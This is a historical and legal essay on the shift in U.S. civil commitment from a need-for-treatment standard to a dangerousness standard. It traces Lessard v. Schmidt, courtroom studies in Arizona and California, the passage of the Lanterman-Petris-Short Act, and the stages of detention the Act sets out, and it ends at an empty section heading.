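# Lessard v. Schmidt, the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act and the move from need for treatment to dangerousness in civil commitment

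## Civil commitment before the reform

Civil commitment is the confinement of a person in a mental hospital, by court order or on other official authority, without a criminal conviction. In the United States, state law sets most of the rules. Until the late 1960s, many states let a judge commit a mentally ill person who doctors believed would benefit from care, usually with no end date. California abandoned that approach in the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967, and in 1972 a federal court in Wisconsin held in *Lessard v. Schmidt* that the Constitution did not allow it. The reforms required instead that the person be dangerous or, in California, either dangerous or unable to meet basic needs. They also added time limits and adversary hearings, and other states followed.

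### Two powers and the word "civil"

American lawyers trace the state's authority to confine the mentally ill to two sources: the police power, which also underlies the criminal law and lets the state protect the public from harm, and *parens patriae*, which lets it act as guardian for people who cannot look after themselves. What a state has to show about a patient depends on which power it uses. Wexler and Scoville (1971) reported on a year of fieldwork in Arizona in *The Administration of Psychiatric Justice*. The first part of their report, *The Civil Commitment Process*, explains that a patient held under the police power must be a danger to society. Under a pure *parens patriae* statute, the patient does not have to be dangerous, only mentally ill and in need of care and treatment, a rule known as the need-for-treatment standard.

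Criminal defendants have protections against the police power, including notice of the charge, a lawyer and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts did not extend the same protections to mental patients because they classed commitment as civil. On this view, the state acted as a guardian seeking the patient's good, so the patient had little need for rules designed to protect a defendant from a prosecutor. Swan (1973), in *A New Emancipation*, found that courts routinely rejected constitutional challenges on the ground that commitment laws were "civil and rehabilitative" and not penal. By the 1970s a number of federal judges had come to treat this as an exchange. *Due Process-Involuntary Civil Confinement*, a 1976 law review comment, explains that the patient gets fewer safeguards at the hearing and the state owes him treatment in return.

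The guardian's argument covered more people than it should have. In *Lessard v. Schmidt*, Judge Sprecher repeated the observation that no law would let the state lock up a man because a sociologist rated him 80 percent likely to commit a felony, but a court would probably accept a psychiatrist's recommendation to commit him in the same circumstances. The excuse for the difference was that the hospital might help him. A state could therefore confine someone mainly to protect other people and still use the relaxed procedure that was justified as helping him.

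### How the ground widened

The English king was guardian of a lunatic's person and property. According to Sprecher, officials placed the lunatic with a friend, who received an allowance for his keep. In lucid moments the lunatic managed his own property and exercised his civil rights, and the king owed him an accounting. Public asylums barely existed. American state governments inherited the Crown's guardianship, but they eventually used it to confine people in institutions, and this confinement could be total and permanent.

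The first mental hospital in the colonies dates from 1751, and few others opened before the middle of the nineteenth century, so the people in them were mostly violent or plainly deranged. A New York statute of 1788, which followed an English act of 1744, made danger the criterion for confinement. Two or more justices could issue a warrant to confine the "furiously madd", whose disorder made it dangerous to let them go about. Other lunatics stayed with friends and relatives.

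The grounds for commitment grew as asylums multiplied. In 1845 Josiah Oakes, an inmate of a Massachusetts institution, brought a habeas corpus action, a proceeding in which a judge decides whether a detention is lawful. The Massachusetts Supreme Court based the right to restrain the insane on "that great law of humanity" and applied it to people dangerous "to themselves or others". Danger to oneself was a new ground, and it had more to do with protecting the person than the public. The court also told judges to ask whether restraint was necessary for the patient's restoration or would be "conducive thereto". It is unclear whether the court meant this as a further condition or as a separate ground for restraint. If it was a separate ground, it was already a treatment standard. The court allowed restraint only for as long as it was necessary, but did not define dangerousness.

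Sprecher concedes that there was a humane case for the change, since an asylum was kinder than what came before. Towns had been driving out the insane poor along with other paupers, and these people wandered the country in bands.

Illinois law showed the danger of leaving so much to other people's judgment. It allowed a husband to have his wife committed at his request, and Elizabeth Packard's husband did so in 1860. She insisted that she was sane and that he wanted to be rid of her, and she got out after three years. She then campaigned for stricter laws, and she and others led several legislatures to forbid commitment without a jury trial. These laws changed who made the decision but did little to change what had to be proved, and the requirement of danger continued to erode.

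Jury trials in commitment cases did not last either. Most state courts that considered the question ruled that constitutional guarantees of jury trial did not apply to civil commitment, and Swan, drawing on a 1971 American Bar Foundation survey, reported that no state required a jury in every case.

By then many statutes no longer required danger as a ground for commitment. Wisconsin's statute let a judge commit a person if satisfied that the person was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment". In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the United States Supreme Court cited the American Bar Foundation's count of such laws, which Swan quotes.

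| Ground for commitment in the statute | States |
|---|---|
| Danger to self or others only | 9 |
| Need for care or treatment as an alternative ground | 18 |
| Need for care or treatment only | 6 |
| No criteria at all | "a few" |

In at least 24 states, a judge could commit a person whom nobody thought dangerous. This count is based only on the wording of the statutes, which could have little effect. Arizona's law, for example, technically allowed commitment only on a showing of danger, but a petition to detain someone for examination had to allege only mental illness and a need for "supervision, care or treatment".

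### From petition to order

Some patients entered mental hospitals without going through a court. In New York a hospital could hold someone for up to 60 days on a petition and two doctors' certificates, and a judge took part only if the patient asked for a hearing. Court commitment was still the most common route into mental hospitals, though its share of admissions fell from 50.9 percent in 1956 to 39.6 percent in 1961. *The Civil Commitment Process* describes the court process in detail.

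Almost anyone could begin a civil commitment by filing a petition. In Arizona, 71 percent of commitments were started by a guardian, a spouse, next of kin or someone who lived with the patient. Many petitions contained conclusions and hardly any facts. One that led to a detention order alleged, without particulars, that a man had behaved violently, had memory lapses and might harm himself and others. It added that he used credit cards "without usual restraint". In another, the petitioner complained that a woman talked fast, dressed oddly and wanted driving lessons. A father who had not seen his son for four years found him living like a hippie and petitioned to have him committed. The son spent several days in detention before he was released, after psychiatrists testified that he showed no sign of mental illness. In another case, the court committed an old man who was confused and had wandered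 from home.

Once a judge approved the petition, a sheriff's deputy picked the person up, usually read him the notice of hearing on the spot, and took him to the county hospital or, in many counties, the jail. One fairly populous county kept its patients in padded cells in the jail. Two physicians, who did not have to be psychiatrists, then examined him. These examinations could be short, and in Wisconsin, Alberta Lessard's consisted of interviews of ten or fifteen minutes.

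In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, the hearing took place in a small room on the psychiatric ward. The patient's court-appointed lawyer asked the petitioner whether the petition was true. He then asked for the opinion of a psychiatrist, who typically replied that the patient had a major psychiatric disorder and should go to the state hospital. A second psychiatrist agreed. The bailiff led the patient out, often before anyone had asked the patient for a statement, and the judge ordered the patient committed "as an incompetent".

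An Arizona commitment order had no fixed term and no appeal, though the patient could seek a rehearing once a year. Wexler and Scoville found an extreme case in a courthouse file. In January 1912 a probate judge committed a 19-year-old woman. The examining doctors reported that she laughed a good deal, wanted to dance and had made no threats. They thought her condition was probably temporary, but she was still in the hospital at 78.

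Patients also lost many legal rights. In Wisconsin, a person found mentally ill could not vote, drive or serve on a jury, and faced restrictions on making contracts and on working as a nurse, dentist or lawyer. State law presumed even voluntary patients incompetent until someone proved otherwise. Some of these losses were more severe than those that followed a criminal conviction, and they affected more people. Sprecher cites 679,000 people in mental institutions in 1963, compared with 250,000 in state and federal prisons.

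### What observers saw in court

The Arizona team watched more than 50 hearings in 1970 and 1971, and interviewed judges, lawyers and doctors in every county. The Maricopa County court kept no transcript, so the hearings the team reproduced come from notes that two observers took at each one and compared afterwards. Hearings there averaged 4.7 minutes, and the team saw one judge hear 18 cases in an afternoon. The patient's lawyer asked roughly four questions per hearing, and one lawyer had himself sworn in and testified against his client. The county paid lawyers $10 a case, with a $50 minimum for the afternoon.

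In Pima County, around Tucson, hearings averaged 27 minutes. They had once been much like Maricopa's, but in September 1970 the county began to screen petitions and steer people towards local treatment, and the load fell from 15 or 20 hearings a week to two or three. The extra time allowed real testimony, which public defenders asked questions about, but judges did not always apply a stricter test. In one case a psychiatrist was asked whether a young mother would cause trouble for herself if left alone, and he answered that she would be "a nuisance to others". The woman's own mother thought that she could manage, but the woman had struck a laboratory technician and had been in hospital 13 times since 1964. The judge found that without supervision she would be a danger to herself, and committed her.

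Work from other states supports the same conclusion. The sociologist Thomas Scheff studied commitment in a midwestern state in the early 1960s. According to *The Civil Commitment Process*, he found that rural courts screened cases more and reasoned about them more carefully than urban courts, partly because officials there often knew the person. Luis Kutner's 1962 article on Chicago centered on one case, that of Michael Duzynski, a Polish immigrant. According to *Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill* (1968), the police took Duzynski to the state hospital because his building manager said he was insane, and he hanged himself there. *Reformed Commitment Procedures*, a later courtroom study, cites both Kutner and Scheff as evidence that psychiatric examinations were cursory.

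Sprecher quotes a study by Gupta of 55 New York cases. Lawyers pressed for release in 18, and 12 of those patients were released. All but one of the other 37 were committed. Gupta acknowledged that the gap could have other causes. One obvious possibility is that lawyers fought hardest for the patients with the best cases. In Michigan, 221 patients at Kalamazoo State Hospital petitioned for habeas corpus, and 198 won release because of defects in their original admission, such as petitions that stated too few facts or doctors' certificates that relied on hearsay.

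Four-minute hearings and badly drafted certificates do not prove that the patients were well, since a hearing can be short because the answer is obvious and a poor certificate can describe a very sick person. But the Arizona observations show that judges there often had little means of telling. Patients' lawyers seldom cross-examined the doctors actively, and in the Maricopa hearings they asked them only for their recommendations. The observers were not neutral, either. Wexler and Scoville hoped for "major reforms", and *Arizona's Mental Health Services Act*, by Shuman, Hegland and Wexler, credits their study with prompting the legislature to rewrite the law in 1974. *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment* warns more generally that people on both sides used research on commitment mainly as "ammunition", and that few studies looked at the process itself.

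### The case for informality

Doctors wanted little formality because a formal hearing took time, cost money, and made a sick person listen while his family described his behavior to a judge. Many supporters of simpler procedures thought the petitions, warrants and juries inherited from the nineteenth century treated illness like a crime. They wanted patients to reach a hospital early and without disgrace.

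Davidson, a psychiatrist writing in 1965, called the requirement to notify the patient "the most infuriating of the legal features of commitment". A paranoid man who learns that his family means to commit him may run away or turn violent, and a severely depressed one may kill himself. The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency, had addressed this worry in a 1951 model statute that let a court send the notice to someone other than the patient, and most states adopted a similar provision. Lawyers replied that being held on a locked ward is at least as much of a shock as being told why. Their reply does not cover the suicidal patient who is still at home, but by the time doctors had examined someone and could say that notice would harm him, a deputy had usually served it.

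The same concern for the patient's good shaped how lawyers and judges behaved. Most of the Arizona lawyers thought they should not keep a client from "needed treatment", and they relied on the examining doctors to tell them who needed it. One judge told the interviewers that he had no jurisdiction to commit Indians to the state hospital but did it "all the time" for their benefit, and that he saw no point in appointing a lawyer for a proceeding that was illegal anyway.

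This defense depends on the hospital providing treatment. In 1965 Wisconsin's public mental hospitals had one physician for every 175 patients, while the American Psychiatric Association's standard was one for every 30 in admission and intensive treatment units and one for every 150 in continued care. Kenneth Donaldson's father had him committed in Florida in 1957, with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. The hospital kept him for fourteen and a half years and, according to *Due Process-Involuntary Civil Confinement*, gave him little or no psychiatric care.

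## How California came to rewrite its commitment law in 1967

California's old law gave judges two grounds for sending someone to a state hospital. The first covered people whose mental condition left them "in need of supervision, treatment, care or restraint". The second covered people who had the same need and were also dangerous to themselves, to others or to property. *The History of the Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act*, a training talk by Davis for the advocacy group Disability Rights California, describes both grounds. Everyone who met the second ground already met the first, so a judge never had to find that a patient was dangerous.

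### The subcommittee and its staff

In 1963 President Kennedy urged the country to look after mentally ill and developmentally disabled people in their own communities. Jesse Unruh, the Democratic Speaker of the California Assembly, had chaired Kennedy's 1960 campaign in the state. Also in 1963, Unruh created an Assembly subcommittee on mental health services and appointed two Democrats, Jerome Waldie and Nicholas Petris, and one Republican, Frank Lanterman. *The forgotten report that upended mental health care in California*, by the journalist Dan Morain, follows the reform from there, largely through the work of Arthur Bolton, the subcommittee's lead staff member.

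Bolton visited DeWitt State Hospital, east of Sacramento, and in July 1964 wrote the members a confidential report. He found the hospital "worse than I expected". Patients worked without pay in the hospital laundry, in heat of at least 100 degrees, and some of the bags weighed more than 100 pounds. Staff used restraints liberally, and Bolton doubted the "therapeutic value" of stripping a feeble old patient and tying the patient to a bed. Four weeks earlier, police had arrested a psychiatric technician on homicide charges over a patient's death. One doctor had prescribed an enema for the swollen stomach of a patient who turned out to be pregnant.

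The subcommittee dealt with developmental disabilities first. Its 1965 legislation created two regional centers, the start of a network that eventually replaced hospitals that had once housed more than 10,000 people. The subcommittee then turned to the state mental hospitals. According to Davis, the California Medical Association had already reported in 1965 that these hospitals could not treat their patients adequately.

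### *The Dilemma of Mental Commitments in California*

Bolton and his colleagues published their 204-page report on November 24, 1966, the same month Ronald Reagan won the governorship. They had surveyed the state's commitment courts and found that the average hearing lasted 4.7 minutes, the same figure researchers later recorded in Maricopa County, Arizona. A third of the hearings took less than two minutes. More than a quarter of the people facing commitment objected, "often by weeping or by begging not to be sent away".

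The staff conceded that such a casual process might have been defensible if the hospitals made people well. But the prognosis for 61 percent of state hospital patients was "poor" or "guarded". This figure weakened the case for committing people for their own good. It also gave the reformers reason for caution, because a poor prognosis can reflect the illness as much as the hospital, and many of these patients would need care for years wherever they lived.

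In December 1966, Vincent Thomas, a member of the Assembly, published extracts from the report for his constituents in a newspaper column, *Major Overhaul Suggested For Mental Health System*. California's state hospitals admitted 16,322 people in 1955, 13,534 of them (83 percent) involuntarily. In 1965 they admitted 22,189, 13,612 of them (61 percent) involuntarily. Almost all the growth came from voluntary patients, which gave the staff some reason to think that many patients would accept help without a court order. Thomas also passed on the report's estimate that only about a quarter of mentally ill people were dangerous or potentially dangerous, and its complaint that families and communities "dumped" the elderly and the poor in state hospitals whether or not they were ill.

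The staff traced these failures to a conflict of purpose. California was using one system for "custody of the dangerous and treatment of the sick", and in their view it did neither job well. Courts sent harmless people to locked wards out of concern for public safety, and the hospitals had so many people to hold that they gave them little treatment. The report also drew on Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who had argued in *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961) that calling someone mentally ill often expresses other people's ideas of normal behavior. "Madness, like beauty, may exist in the eye of the beholder," the staff wrote. The case against the courts did not depend on this argument, because someone who believed in mental illness could still object to a two-minute hearing.

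The main remedy was a network of local emergency service units. Social workers, nurses, psychologists and physicians would respond at any hour, and people could get counseling, suicide prevention, or medical, legal and social help "without stigma or legal disabilities". They could choose their own doctors and stop treatment at any time. A unit could hold someone involuntarily only if a doctor concluded that the person was gravely disabled, or was an immediate threat to others and had refused voluntary treatment. Even then, the person would spend at most a few weeks on a locked ward, and the facility would have to "actually provide treatment".

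The staff wanted to abolish the commitment courts rather than give people longer hearings and better lawyers. They expected the hospital population to drop quickly once the courts were gone, and predicted that state hospitals "as we now know them" would cease to exist. The emergency units were meant to take in people who would otherwise have gone to the state hospitals.

Newspapers paid more attention to the 4.7-minute figure than to the recommendations. It appeared on the front pages of the *Los Angeles Herald Examiner* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* on November 28.

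### AB 1220 reaches the Senate

By the time the subcommittee had its report, Waldie had won a seat in Congress and Petris one in the state Senate. Lanterman remained, and Unruh made him chairman. Unruh also had a tactical reason to want a Republican to lead. According to *The Republican who emptied the asylums*, Capitol Weekly's profile of Lanterman, Reagan relied on Lanterman to guide him through the legislature and would more readily sign a bill Lanterman sponsored. Bolton later thought that Reagan might not have signed at all without him.

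Lanterman and Petris presented their bill, AB 1220, at a press conference in early May 1967. Lanterman told reporters that under the existing law a person could be committed indefinitely on anyone's word that he needed treatment, and he called this "one of the most drastic deprivations of a person's liberty possible". Petris said that every county would have to set up a local committee and make full use of its public and private facilities, with an emphasis on voluntary treatment.

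Morain's *The complicated birth of the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* describes two halves of the 36-page bill. One ended indefinite commitment, put short limits on detention and gave hospital patients the right to refuse surgery, wear their own clothes, receive unopened mail and speak privately on the telephone. The other moved responsibility for care from the state hospitals to the counties. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, according to Davis, although Capitol Weekly reports a unanimous vote.

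AB 1220 then stalled in the Senate, where Alan Short, a Democrat from Stockton, had his own bill. Ten years earlier Short had co-written the Short-Doyle Act, under which the state and the counties each paid half the cost of local mental health services. His new bill, SB 677, would raise the state's share to 75 percent. County officials liked that, and they feared AB 1220 would bring them new costs. Law enforcement officials expected crime to rise if patients left the hospitals. Stockton also had a large state hospital that employed many of Short's constituents. Short used his influence to block AB 1220 in the Senate, and when SB 677 reached the Assembly, Lanterman and Unruh blocked it in return.

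### The bargain of August 4

Short gave his own account at a hearing seventeen years later, recorded in the California Legislature's *Civil Commitment in Mental Health* (1984). He said he had asked Lanterman to find another bill because the local clinics needed the money, but Lanterman refused. Lanterman admitted that he needed Short's support because a senator who was also a doctor disliked the proposal. Short read the proposal and disliked it too. He brought in judges from Stockton and the director of a community facility, and together they drew up "many, many amendments". Lanterman accepted them so readily that Short was surprised, and then accepted a second batch.

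In 1973 Short had described much less cooperation. He said that the Assembly had put the Act into his "poor little Senate bill" and that he had nothing to do with adding his name to it. In both accounts, the Assembly took over his bill. Short then wrote to Reagan urging him to sign it, which fits the 1984 account better.

A conference committee of both houses settled the final text on August 4, the last day of the session. Bolton remembered making the amendments within a few hours and rushing the bill to both chambers. The committee put the new commitment rules into SB 677 and increased the money for the county programs that Short favored. It took out much of the second half of AB 1220. Lanterman recorded in a note to himself that the committee had removed every section that required counties to develop plans and every section on county costs. He wrote that what remained made "badly needed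 procedural reforms" but no new financing or administrative changes.

The bill also lost its emergency units. Morain attributes this partly to John Schmitz, a state senator and member of the far-right John Birch Society, who could have stopped the bill. Davis also calls him the swing vote. Some far-right activists compared mental health legislation to the Soviet practice of putting dissidents in psychiatric institutions, and Lanterman spent years answering them.

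Reagan's Department of Finance still worried that costs could rise sharply. Spencer Williams, who ran the state's health and welfare agency, addressed this concern in an internal memo to the governor. He wrote that, under an understanding with Lanterman, the state assumed it had "no legal or moral obligation to fund" the services local governments proposed, whatever the total cost.

It is not clear how this fits with a larger state share for the counties. The 75 percent probably applied only to programs that the state agreed to support. A county would then pay less for an approved clinic, but it could not make the state pay three-quarters of the cost of a full set of services for former patients. The Act also did not require counties to build those services.

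Reagan signed the bill on September 2, 1967, without a press release. The Act did not take effect until July 1, 1969, which gave the counties time to prepare, although the law now required little of them. *The Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* (2021), by the California Assembly Health and Judiciary Committees, lists the Act's official citation as SB 677 (Short), which still names only one author.

### Bardach on political skill

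The political scientist Eugene Bardach watched the campaign closely as it happened. His 1972 book, *The Skill Factor in Politics* (reissued as Bardach, 2023), starts from the fact that most observers gave the reformers little chance and at one point wrote them off. He argues that political science could not explain why they won because it had no workable theory of skill. By skill he means a quality of people's actions rather than a personal trait. Skillful moves are well timed, efficient, inventive and suited to the particular contest.

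On his account, someone who wants to change a policy has four problems. That person must design a proposal that can attract the right mix of interests, and recruit a coalition with useful resources, such as information or control over procedure. They must also deal with opponents, through timing, sabotage or control of the agenda, and keep their own organization going while events change around it. They need only "enough" support from the interests that influence the people who decide.

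The events of 1967 match this closely. The subcommittee's report gave the reformers facts their opponents lacked, and Brewer (1974), reviewing the book in *On Being Crazy in California*, singles out Bardach's emphasis on information as a resource. Unruh's control of the Assembly let him hold Short's bill until Short was ready to deal. Lanterman met reluctant lobbyists at his booth in the Senator Hotel bar, scribbled on napkins and adjusted the text. He gave up provisions that frightened the counties, the Department of Finance and Schmitz, and kept the ones he and Petris cared about most.

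A theory of this kind can easily become circular if winners are judged skillful because they won. To guard against that, Bardach compares the commitment campaign with four other disputes in California mental health politics, including fights over the hospital budget and the licensing of psychologists. He draws on interviews, documents and a survey of people who followed the subject. He counts a campaign as successful when the authorities adopt the policy, which is a narrower measure than the reformers' own. The 1966 report had proposed closing one route and opening another, but by August the legislature had voted to close the first without requiring anyone to provide the second.

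### What the record shows about motives

There is strong evidence from the time that civil liberties mattered to the sponsors. The concern appears throughout the 1966 report and the press conference, and the first purpose listed in an early text of *The Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* is to end "inappropriate, indefinite, and involuntary commitment". Lanterman kept the civil liberties provisions when he was giving up others. His reasons are less clear. He had voted against laws banning racial discrimination by businesses and landlords, so a general attachment to civil rights does not explain his concern. He had collected reports of disease outbreaks and children's deaths in state institutions since the 1950s, and in 1956 he complained that hospitals were still taking old people who did not belong there. Valerie Bradley, who worked on the reform for the Assembly, thought that he had become convinced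 the cause was right and also saw it as "a bit of legacy".

County money was plainly what Short wanted, and he never hid it.

Saving money is the most disputed motive. Thomas's column shows that the report's staff expected a modern system to cost less in the long run, and Lanterman meant the money saved on hospitals to pay for care outside them. Reagan's finance officials wanted to avoid new spending, and they succeeded. Half a century later, *It's Time to Modernize the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act*, from the hospital association HASC, went further and described "significantly reducing state institutional expense" as part of the Act's intent. The papers from 1967 support the narrower claim that the administration accepted the bill on condition that it would not cost more.

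The administration was already cutting the hospitals by other means. Staff lists from May 1967, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Issue Papers*, propose removing about 1,590 positions from the hospitals for the mentally ill by the end of June, before either house had agreed on a commitment law. After that, the hospitals would lose about 100 care positions for every drop of 255 patients. Officials could plan on a drop because the number of patients had been falling for years, from 37,489 in 1959 to 26,567 at the end of 1966, under Reagan's Democratic predecessor, Pat Brown.

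Some later accounts of the Act's purpose have less evidence behind them. The text of a bill before the California Legislature (2019) says the Act was intended to curb abuses in the hospitals and end unjustified lifetime commitments, which agrees with what the sponsors said in 1967. It adds that the early proposals would have curtailed judicial oversight and returned admission decisions to doctors. This reflects the 1966 report's hostility to the commitment courts but omits the limits the report proposed for doctors. Morain sees an implicit hope in the Act that families would look after former patients, though he cites no statement from 1967 to that effect. The popular belief that Reagan set out to empty the hospitals has the weakest support. Bolton, who negotiated the bill, remembered that Reagan was "not really opposed to any of it" and did not much care about the subject.

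## How the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act works, stage by stage

Under the Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act, a person passes through a series of detentions, each with its own time limit. To hold the person longer, someone has to make a new case for detention. The Nevada Senate Committee on Health, Welfare and State Institutions' *Minutes of Meeting #10* (1973) reprint the Act as amended up to 1971. This version is close to the original but includes a few safeguards the legislature added later.

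The Act states that mentally disordered people "may no longer be judicially committed". In *Civil Commitment of the Mentally Ill in California*, Hart (1974) thought this was partly "semantic shuffling", because the Act uses the terms "evaluation" and "certification" but still allows hospitals to confine people against their will. Other laws continued to govern sex offenders, mentally disordered criminal offenders and people with intellectual disabilities.

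The Act took effect on July 1, 1969, and two days later a San Diego judge declared it unconstitutional. Some summaries date it to 1972, possibly because of the rules for patients already in the hospitals, whose commitments the Act did not cancel at once. Each state hospital had until June 30, 1970, to list its gravely disabled patients. The counties then had until July 1, 1972, to seek conservatorships for those who needed them. If a county did not file for a listed patient, the old commitment ended and the patient could leave.

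| Stage | Ground | Who decides | Time limit | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour hold | Danger to self or others, or grave disability | Police officer or authorized professional, then the hospital | 72 hours | No court review |
| 14-day certification | The same | Two members of the hospital's professional staff | 14 days | Habeas corpus |
| Second certification | Suicide threat or attempt, and an imminent threat of suicide | Two members of the hospital's professional staff | 14 days | Habeas corpus |
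| Commitment for danger to others | Harm, attempt or threat, and an imminent threat of substantial physical harm | Judge or unanimous jury | 90 days | Trial |
| Conservatorship | Grave disability | Judge or jury | One year, renewable | Trial, and a rehearing every six months |

Two invented people, Carol and Ray, show how the stages fit together. Carol has swallowed a bottle of sleeping pills and tells the police she will try again. Ray hears voices and believes every shop in town poisons its food. He has slept in a bus station since he lost his room, and he has never hurt or threatened anyone.

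### The first 72 hours

A police officer can start a hold by taking a person to a hospital that the county has chosen for the purpose. Staff at such a hospital, or other professionals the county has authorized, can also start one. Whoever starts the hold needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the person, because of a mental disorder, is a danger to others, a danger to himself, or gravely disabled. The original Act defined a gravely disabled person as one "unable to provide for his basic personal needs for food, clothing, or shelter". The legislature widened this definition in 2023.

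Any one of these grounds is enough. The section, as the California Supreme Court quoted it in *Thorn v. Superior Court* (1970), joins them with "or". Some press accounts use "and", but then the police could hold neither Carol, who can feed and house herself, nor Ray, who is a danger to nobody.

The officer must describe in writing what he saw and why he believes the person meets one of the grounds. Staff then examine the patient's medical and psychological condition and his social, financial and legal situation. They must release him early if he no longer needs evaluation or treatment. If they can help him properly without detaining him, they must offer it on a voluntary basis. Neither Carol nor Ray can ask a judge to review the hold.

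At first, the 72 hours could exclude weekends and holidays if the hospital did not offer evaluation and treatment on those days. In *Doe v. Gallinot* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described a hold that lasted about 120 hours because it spanned a weekend. The legislature changed the rule in 1978 to count those days.

Ray's sister could also start the process, but she would have to ask a county agency to prepare a petition. A screening agency would interview her and, where possible, Ray, and try to persuade him to accept help voluntarily. The county could go to court only if it found probable cause and he refused help. If the judge ordered an evaluation, Ray could stay where he was until the appointment and bring a friend or a lawyer to it. The police could detain him only if he failed to turn up. Knowingly seeking a false petition was a misdemeanor.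 This process was much stricter than the one in Arizona, where a relative's vague petition could lead straight to detention.

The Act also gives hospitals less reason to be overcautious. If staff release a patient before the 72 hours are up and he then hurts someone, neither the professional in charge nor the officer who brought him in is liable. Similar protection applies at the later hospital stages.

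### Certification for 14 days

The hospital can keep Carol or Ray after the hold only if its professional staff find that one of the three grounds still applies and have offered voluntary treatment, which the patient has not accepted. The hospital must also have the staff and equipment to provide treatment. The professional in charge, or a physician acting for that person, signs a certificate along with a second professional, normally a physician who took part in the evaluation. The hospital gives the patient a copy and files another with the court, but a judge reviews the case only if somebody asks.

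To make asking for release easy, the Act lets the patient, or anyone acting for him, tell a member of the treatment staff that he wants to leave. The staff member must provide a form to sign and pass it on, and intentionally failing to do so is a misdemeanor. Once the court has the petition, it must release the patient or hold a hearing within two court days. The patient can have a court-appointed lawyer. The judge must release him if none of the grounds for holding him applies, if the hospital never offered him voluntary treatment, if he accepted it, or if the hospital cannot treat him.

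Part of this protection came from an early lawsuit and a quick amendment. Eugene Callahan, the patient in the San Diego case, argued that a doctor's certificate should not be enough to hold him for 14 days without prior notice, a hearing or advice about a lawyer. The state's high court did not rule on his challenge because, by the time it considered the case, he was free and the legislature had required hospitals to tell patients about their right to counsel. In *Thorn*, decided the same day, a psychiatric foundation challenged an order letting a nonprofit group's lawyers visit and represent certified patients. According to Hart, the justices unanimously upheld the order.

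The hospital can certify Carol a second time and keep her for another 14 days if she threatened or attempted suicide before or during her stay and still presents "an imminent threat of taking" her own life. She can request release through the same habeas process. Counting the hold, she can spend 31 days in the hospital as a suicidal patient, or 33 if the hold spans an uncounted weekend. The hospital must then release her, even if her doctors expect her to try again, unless she agrees to stay or fits one of the other categories. Hart notes that the Act allowed staff to reclassify a suicidal patient as gravely disabled or dangerous to others, but that some courts apparently did not permit it.

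### Up to 90 days for people who threaten others

Neither Carol nor Ray qualifies for the next stage, which applies to a patient who presents an imminent threat of substantial physical harm to others because of a mental disorder. The patient must also have harmed or tried to harm someone in an act that led to his detention, or have threatened, attempted or inflicted harm once in custody. An earlier threat does not count by itself, so a man whom the police bring in for threatening to kill his neighbor, and who then behaves quietly on the ward, must leave after 17 days unless another ground applies.

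The head of the hospital petitions the court and attaches sworn statements describing the patient's behavior in detail. The patient gets a lawyer and can demand a jury, which must be unanimous to commit him. The court must begin the proceedings within four court days. The hospital must release the patient if the court reaches no decision within 30 days, not counting delays his lawyer requested.

A commitment lasts up to 90 days from the judgment, a limit that the legislature later raised to 180. Under the original limit, the first two stages and the commitment total up to 107 days, plus the time the court takes to decide. To renew the commitment, the hospital must show that the patient threatened, attempted or inflicted harm again during the 90 days and that he is still an imminent threat. The hospital must release a patient who stays peaceful, even if his doctors think he is peaceful only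 because he is in a hospital.

### Conservatorship

Ray can stay much longer if he is placed under a conservatorship. The doctor in charge can recommend one to the county after concluding that Ray is gravely disabled and will not or cannot accept treatment voluntarily. A county investigator must look into every available alternative and may recommend conservatorship to the court only if nothing else is suitable. The investigator's report covers Ray's health, money, family and work. The conservator can be a relative, another suitable person or a public agency, but must have no interests that conflict with Ray's.

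The hospital can keep Ray for three days beyond the 14 if it needs the time to arrange a temporary conservatorship. A judge can grant one for up to 30 days on the investigator's report or a sworn statement from the doctor, without hearing from Ray. The temporary conservator must prefer arrangements that let him return to his home, family or friends, but can have him held in a treatment facility if necessary. Ray can challenge that detention by habeas corpus. If he asks for a trial on whether he is gravely disabled, the temporary conservatorship can continue until the trial ends, but for no more than six months. The Act's other deadlines normally bring the case to trial within about 80 days of the petition, even if his lawyer asks for the longest delay.

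At trial, Ray has a lawyer and can choose a judge or a jury. If he loses, the court appoints a conservator and specifies the conservator's powers. These may include placing Ray in a hospital, but a conservatorship does not have to involve confinement. If he cannot live at home or with a relative, the conservator must look first for a suitable place nearby. Once the facility reports that Ray no longer needs its care, the conservator has seven days to move him, or 30 in unusual circumstances. If no placement is available by then, the conservator and the facility agree on the earliest practical date for the move, and the Act sets no final deadline.

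The conservatorship ends automatically after a year. To renew it for another year, the conservator needs two physicians' opinions that Ray is still gravely disabled. The court tells Ray and his lawyer that the year is about to end, and he can demand another trial. If nobody asks for a hearing, the judge can grant the renewal from the written filings alone. Ray can also ask for a rehearing during the year, but no more than once every six months.

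Before the first renewal, he can be held for 20 days in the hospital, six months under a temporary conservator and then a full year, a maximum of a little over 18 and a half months. The Act does not limit the number of renewals. In *Conservatorship of Roulet* (1979), the California Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment's statement that the "theoretical maximum period of detention is life".

### Rights on the ward and outside it

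Hospitals had to post a list of patients' rights in English and Spanish. Besides the rights to clothes, mail and telephone calls that Lanterman and Petris had proposed, patients could see visitors every day, keep and spend some of their own money, and refuse electric shock treatment or a lobotomy. The statute did not list a right to refuse drugs, although state regulations could add rights.

The professional in charge could withhold any listed right for "good cause". Staff had to record the denial in the patient's file, and the patient, his lawyer and state legislators could ask to see the entry. Hart points out that the Act did not define good cause or require notice or a hearing before staff denied a right. As the Act stood in 1971, a psychiatrist could therefore overrule even a patient who refused a lobotomy. The legislature made the right to refuse one absolute in 1973.

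The Act also ended automatic legal incompetence. Nobody could presume a person incompetent because he had received psychiatric evaluation or treatment, voluntarily or not. Patients received a written statement of this rule when they left. Carol can go home after 31 days and still drive, vote and sign a lease. In Wisconsin, by contrast, even a voluntary patient had to prove that he was competent.

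Ray's rights are less secure. The judge who appoints his conservator decides separately whether he may keep his driver's license and make contracts. The conservator takes control of his property. *Roulet* lists other rights that a gravely disabled person might lose under California law, including the right to vote, own a gun, keep custody of children or object to sterilization. A former conservatee is not presumed incompetent, but during the conservatorship he can lose much of what patients lost under the old system.

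### The easier way to hold someone

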